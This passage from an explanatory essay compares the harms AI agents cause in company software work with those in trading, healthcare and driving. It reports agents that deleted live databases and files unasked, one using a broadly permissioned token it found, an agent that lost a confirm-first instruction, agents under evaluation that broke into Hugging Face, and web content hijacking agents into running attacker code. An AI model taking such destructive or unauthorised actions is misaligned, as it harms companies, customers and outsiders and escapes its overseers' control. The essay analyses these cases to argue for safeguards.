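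Cruise could have taken its other cars off the road that night, but its chief executive considered the crash an extremely rare event and kept them running. Its driverless cars stayed in service for three weeks, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits on October 24. The department accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging at a meeting on October 3. Cruise's staff said they had played or tried to play the full video, though a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

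## How the consequences differ from failures in company work

When an agent deletes or changes something in ordinary company work, the company can often restore it from a backup. In healthcare and driving, an agent's mistake can give a patient a fatal dose or kill a pedestrian, and those deaths can't be undone. The contrast is weaker for trading, where the harm is mostly financial, and agents doing company work can also harm people outside the company.

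### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, an American company, runs booking software for car-rental firms. In late April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the deletion took nine seconds and nobody had asked for it.

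*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, explains why nothing stopped the command. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine with the widest permissions Railway offers. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The command also made PocketOS's backups appear to be gone.

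Three months of reservations, payments and customer profiles had disappeared. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, says renters arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars from firms that could not see their bookings. The founder, Jeremy Crane, spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails, and PocketOS resumed some of its service from a three-month-old backup. On Sunday Railway recovered the data from disaster backups kept at another site. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete.

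The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS, the rental firms and their customers. No compensation is publicly known. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes the deletion but omits the recovery, which makes the outcome look worse than it was.

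Other owners have been less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. ICAEW also describes a photographer in Greece who asked Google's Antigravity to sort his files. Antigravity reportedly wiped the whole drive.

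### Six questions about an agent's actions

Wang and Saxena rate agents in seven fields on six questions. The table shows their ratings for four of these fields. "High" always means that the property makes a hijacked or misled agent more harmful.

| | Is the action hard to undo? | Do outsiders write the inputs? | Does harm outrun review? | Do outputs feed other actors? | Does harm look like normal variation? | Is the model the only safeguard? |
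|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Healthcare | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Software work | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Payments | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Driving (not rated by Wang and Saxena) | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The driving row applies the same scale to the robotaxi evidence in earlier sections. A collision cannot be undone, and it can follow a wrong decision within a second or two. Outsiders can put up a misleading sign, but they did not create most of what the car sees. Other drivers react to the car, though the effects mostly stay on nearby streets. A crash is obvious, but it may look like an ordinary accident even when the whole fleet shares the fault. Some safeguards work independently of the driving model, such as the wheel check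 that stopped the Cruise car, but they may act too late.

Wang and Saxena present the ratings, which appear in a preprint, as their own assessment. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude drafted the cross-sector sections, including the figures and tables, under their direction. They took the six questions from the properties that make trading agents dangerous, so it is unsurprising that trading is the only field they rate high on all six. The reasons behind each rating are more useful than the totals. Software agents rate high on four questions and clinical agents on only two, but none of the questions covers how severe the harm is.

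### Undoing an action, and noticing in time

Software work gets a medium rating for irreversibility because engineers can withdraw a faulty release but cannot make a leaked password secret again. Payments also get a medium rating because card companies can reverse a charge, but many bank transfers are final.

The high rating for trading is more debatable. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60% above or below prices shortly before the crash. But they did not cancel the trades of investors who sold at a 30% discount, and they cannot cancel every trade in a falling market without harming the buyers.

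The medium speed rating for software looks too low for some actions. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for any reviewer to keep up. According to ICAEW, Crane was monitoring his agent when it deleted the database and could do nothing.

But a company can delay an action's harmful effects. For example, a 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a deletion that would otherwise take nine seconds. A pharmacist's review similarly allows time to catch an error before a patient takes a drug. A car can't delay a decision to brake in this way, because braking late is itself the failure.

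### Where errors come from and where they spread

Company agents are often more exposed to hostile text than clinical ones. Coding agents read bug reports, software packages and tool descriptions written by strangers. In a lawsuit, the opposing side writes many of the documents that a legal agent has to read. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which malicious web content made groups of cooperating agents run an attacker's code in 58 to 90% of trials. The agents used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026.

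Harm can spread by infection, in which one hijacked agent hijacks others, but it can also spread through agents that nobody has hijacked. When a hijacked trading agent sells, the price falls, and other agents may then sell for sensible reasons. Similarly, doctors who trust a patient's record can spread a false entry in it, and lawyers can spread an invented court case by citing it in good faith.

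Finding and isolating hijacked agents can stop an infection, but it doesn't prevent an agent that is working correctly from acting on a false record. For that, Wang and Saxena recommend controls on what the agents share, such as trading pauses for prices and source information for each entry in a medical record.

Company software has the same problem because developers build on one another's code. If an agent adds a hidden weakness to a widely used package, every company that installs the update gets it too. The code may look normal, so software also gets a high rating for harm that resembles normal variation. The deleted databases are misleading examples because they became news when the loss was obvious. An agent that quietly weakened a company's security might not appear in any list of incidents.

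### Safeguards that the model cannot argue with

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and Cursor had its own. After deleting the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. But it does show that the rules were available to the model and did not stop it.

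An agent can also lose an instruction. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her emails. The agent had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it deleting messages. A hard limit on deletions would have applied even after the instruction was lost.

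The cause of a failure is sometimes disputed. ICAEW cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro disrupted a cost-tracking system for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was a wrongly configured role, which could have led to the same problem with any tool or a person typing commands. This explanation makes the agent look less unusual, but it also supports narrower permissions.

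Payments get the only low rating in the table because transaction limits, identity checks and fraud detection apply to every payer, human or machine. Healthcare gets a medium rating because its dose checks and pharmacist reviews also work outside the model but depend on people being attentive.

A high rating on this question reflects how people currently build trading and software agents, which they can change. Railway closed the gap in its interface within days, but nobody can change what happens to a person after a car hits them.

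### Who bears the loss

A company that gives an agent access to its database chooses the agent, sets its permissions and expects to save money. If the agent fails, the company usually bears much of the loss. Patients, road users and other investors often had no say in the decision to use an agent. The pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged had not agreed to the risk, and an investor whose stop-loss order triggers during a market crash may never have heard of trading agents.

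The distinction has exceptions. Patients in Utah's renewal programme choose to use it, and robotaxi passengers choose the ride. In the simulated headline crash, the agents' owners lost the most. The people waiting for rental cars had no part in PocketOS's choice of a coding tool. But they had a contract with a rental firm, which had one with PocketOS, so each could complain to the company it dealt with or take its business elsewhere. A pedestrian has no contract with a robotaxi company and has to rely on regulators and the courts.

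A company also has less reason to prevent losses that fall on outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $2 million a year and prevents an average of $5 million in harm, of which only $1 million would fall on the firm. Buying it would leave society as a whole $3 million better off but the firm $1 million worse off. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for firms whose agents can spread harm to one another. Each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further its failures can spread.

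Wang and Saxena point out that security tests usually count only successful attacks on the agent under test. Measuring harm to outsiders as well would be a first step towards correcting this. Wang and Saxena suggest counting, for example, how many later decisions relied on a corrupted medical record, or how far each dollar under an attacker's control moved the market price.

### What money can repair

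Wang and Saxena rate trading as highly irreversible, whereas Nagaraj and Lee treat financial losses as reversible. Both can be right, because Wang and Saxena ask whether anyone can undo the trade, and Nagaraj and Lee ask whether a later payment can make up for the loss. The table gives a rough answer to each question separately.

| What the agent did | Can anyone undo it? | Can money make up for it? |
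|---|---|---|
| Deleted a database with a separate backup | Yes | Yes, for the lost working time |
| Leaked customers' personal data | No | In part |
| Sold an investor's shares in a crash | Rarely | Yes, if someone is able to pay |
| Caused a death or permanent injury | No | No, though it can pay for care or support a family |

Banks rely on the possibility of repayment. They hold capital, money set aside to absorb losses much larger than the average. Nagaraj and Lee express its role with a standard rule:

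ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Adding cash to an investment with an uncertain outcome lowers the capital it requires by the same amount. If an investment requires $10 million of capital, adding $4 million in cash lowers the requirement to $6 million. This rule works because the cash and the loss are measured in the same unit. A hospital cannot hold a reserve of health to replace what a patient loses, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that capital has no equivalent for agents that can cause irreversible harm.

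Even a financial loss can be more than the person responsible can pay. When a Robinhood agent buys shares with a customer's deposit, the customer can lose only that deposit, but with options the loss can be larger. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares, usually 100 per contract, at a fixed price. In one of Wang and Saxena's examples, a trader sells a put with a fixed price of $100, buys another at $95 for protection, and keeps $1 a share. If the shares become worthless, the trader loses $5 a share on the two puts, less the $1, or $400 in total. If an agent placing the trade leaves out the protective put, the loss can reach $9,900, about 25 times as much.

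A broker can forbid unprotected options, but it can later relax that rule. Wang and Saxena recommend that software outside the model calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before accepting the order. They also describe a fund that sold unprotected options on natural gas in 2018. After the price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more. If clients can't pay what they owe, the loss passes to the broker.

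### Why later correction cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, make the strongest claim about irreversible harm. Their preliminary monograph, dated August 2026, begins with a formula that banks use for loans:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost × amount owed

A loan of $100,000 with a 2% chance of default, on which the bank would lose 40% of the money, has an expected loss of $800. For an agent, they replace each part with a counterpart:

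expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius is the extent of what a harmful action affects. A company can lower the chance of such an action by denying agents permission to delete data, its severity by keeping backups, and its blast radius by storing each customer's data in a separate database. These controls can substitute for one another in reducing the average harm. If backups halve the severity, the average harm falls as much as if harmful actions were half as common.

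Nagaraj and Lee argue that this substitution fails for irreversible harm. For example, suppose a hospital group's agent writes a million drug orders a year. Of these, 1,000 cause harm that a doctor can still correct the next day, and 20 are fatal within hours. The group wants no more than one death a year.

| Control | Correctable errors left uncorrected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
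| Review the next day, finds 95% of errors | 50 | 20 |
| Check before the patient takes the drug, stops 95% of errors | 50 | 1 |

Both controls work equally well for the correctable errors, but better next-day review will not reduce deaths, because even a perfect reviewer would find all 20 fatal orders too late. The group can meet its target only by stopping the orders before they are carried out or by preventing the agent from writing them.

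Nagaraj and Lee prove that no combination of detection and recovery can satisfy the safety requirement if two conditions hold. The first is that the requirement limits the worst outcomes, since a requirement on the average would allow many small improvements to offset a rare disaster. The second, which they call assumption A3, is that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe estimating real ones as the main open problem.

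A3 comes close to assuming its conclusion, since review that can never intervene in time obviously can't prevent the harm. In practice, a pharmacist who holds a prescription is both reviewing it and preventing the overdose. Whether a control acts before the point of no return matters more than whether it is called review or prevention. Railway's 48-hour delay moved that point later, so a review that would once have come too late can now save the data.

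Detection can also prevent later harm of the same kind, even if it comes too late for the first victim. Suppose one fault causes all 20 deaths, spread evenly over the year. If a reviewer traces the first death to that fault the next day and the hospital switches the agent off, that prevents the other 19. The same review would come too late to save anyone if the fault caused all 20 deaths in one afternoon.

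Nagaraj and Lee worry most about a shared model causing harm at many institutions at once, so they recommend limiting in advance how many institutions depend on a single model. Changing suppliers alone may not be enough, because different companies' models make similar errors. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that agents that defer to one another under stress can fail together even if they don't share a model.

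### Differences of kind and differences of degree

On most of the six questions, finance, healthcare and driving differ from company work only in degree. Outsiders write more of a coding agent's inputs than of a clinical agent's, and code spreads at least as easily as a medical note. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so harm from software agents can reach outsiders too. Whether the victims chose the agent also differs only in degree, since a company's leak of personal data harms customers who never agreed to let an agent handle it.

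A death or permanent injury cannot be undone, and a payment does not restore what the person lost, whereas a company can keep a backup of its data at another site and insure itself against a week without sales. Medicine and driving therefore need controls that act before harm occurs, even where the agents rarely fail.

By this standard, trading is closer to company work than to medicine or driving, because investors lose money, which someone can in principle repay. But a trading failure can harm more people at once, since everyone who holds a share is exposed to its price, while a deleted database affects only one company and those that depend on it. If the losses are large enough, nobody may be able to compensate everyone who sold, and a crash that spread to banks or pension funds could harm people who owned no shares.

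The type of work an agent does also doesn't reliably predict how much harm it can cause. Knight Capital's losses and Waymo's school-bus violations both began with ordinary software updates. A coding agent could make the same mistake when editing a company's website and when editing the dose limits in a drug pump, but only the mistake in the pump could kill a patient.
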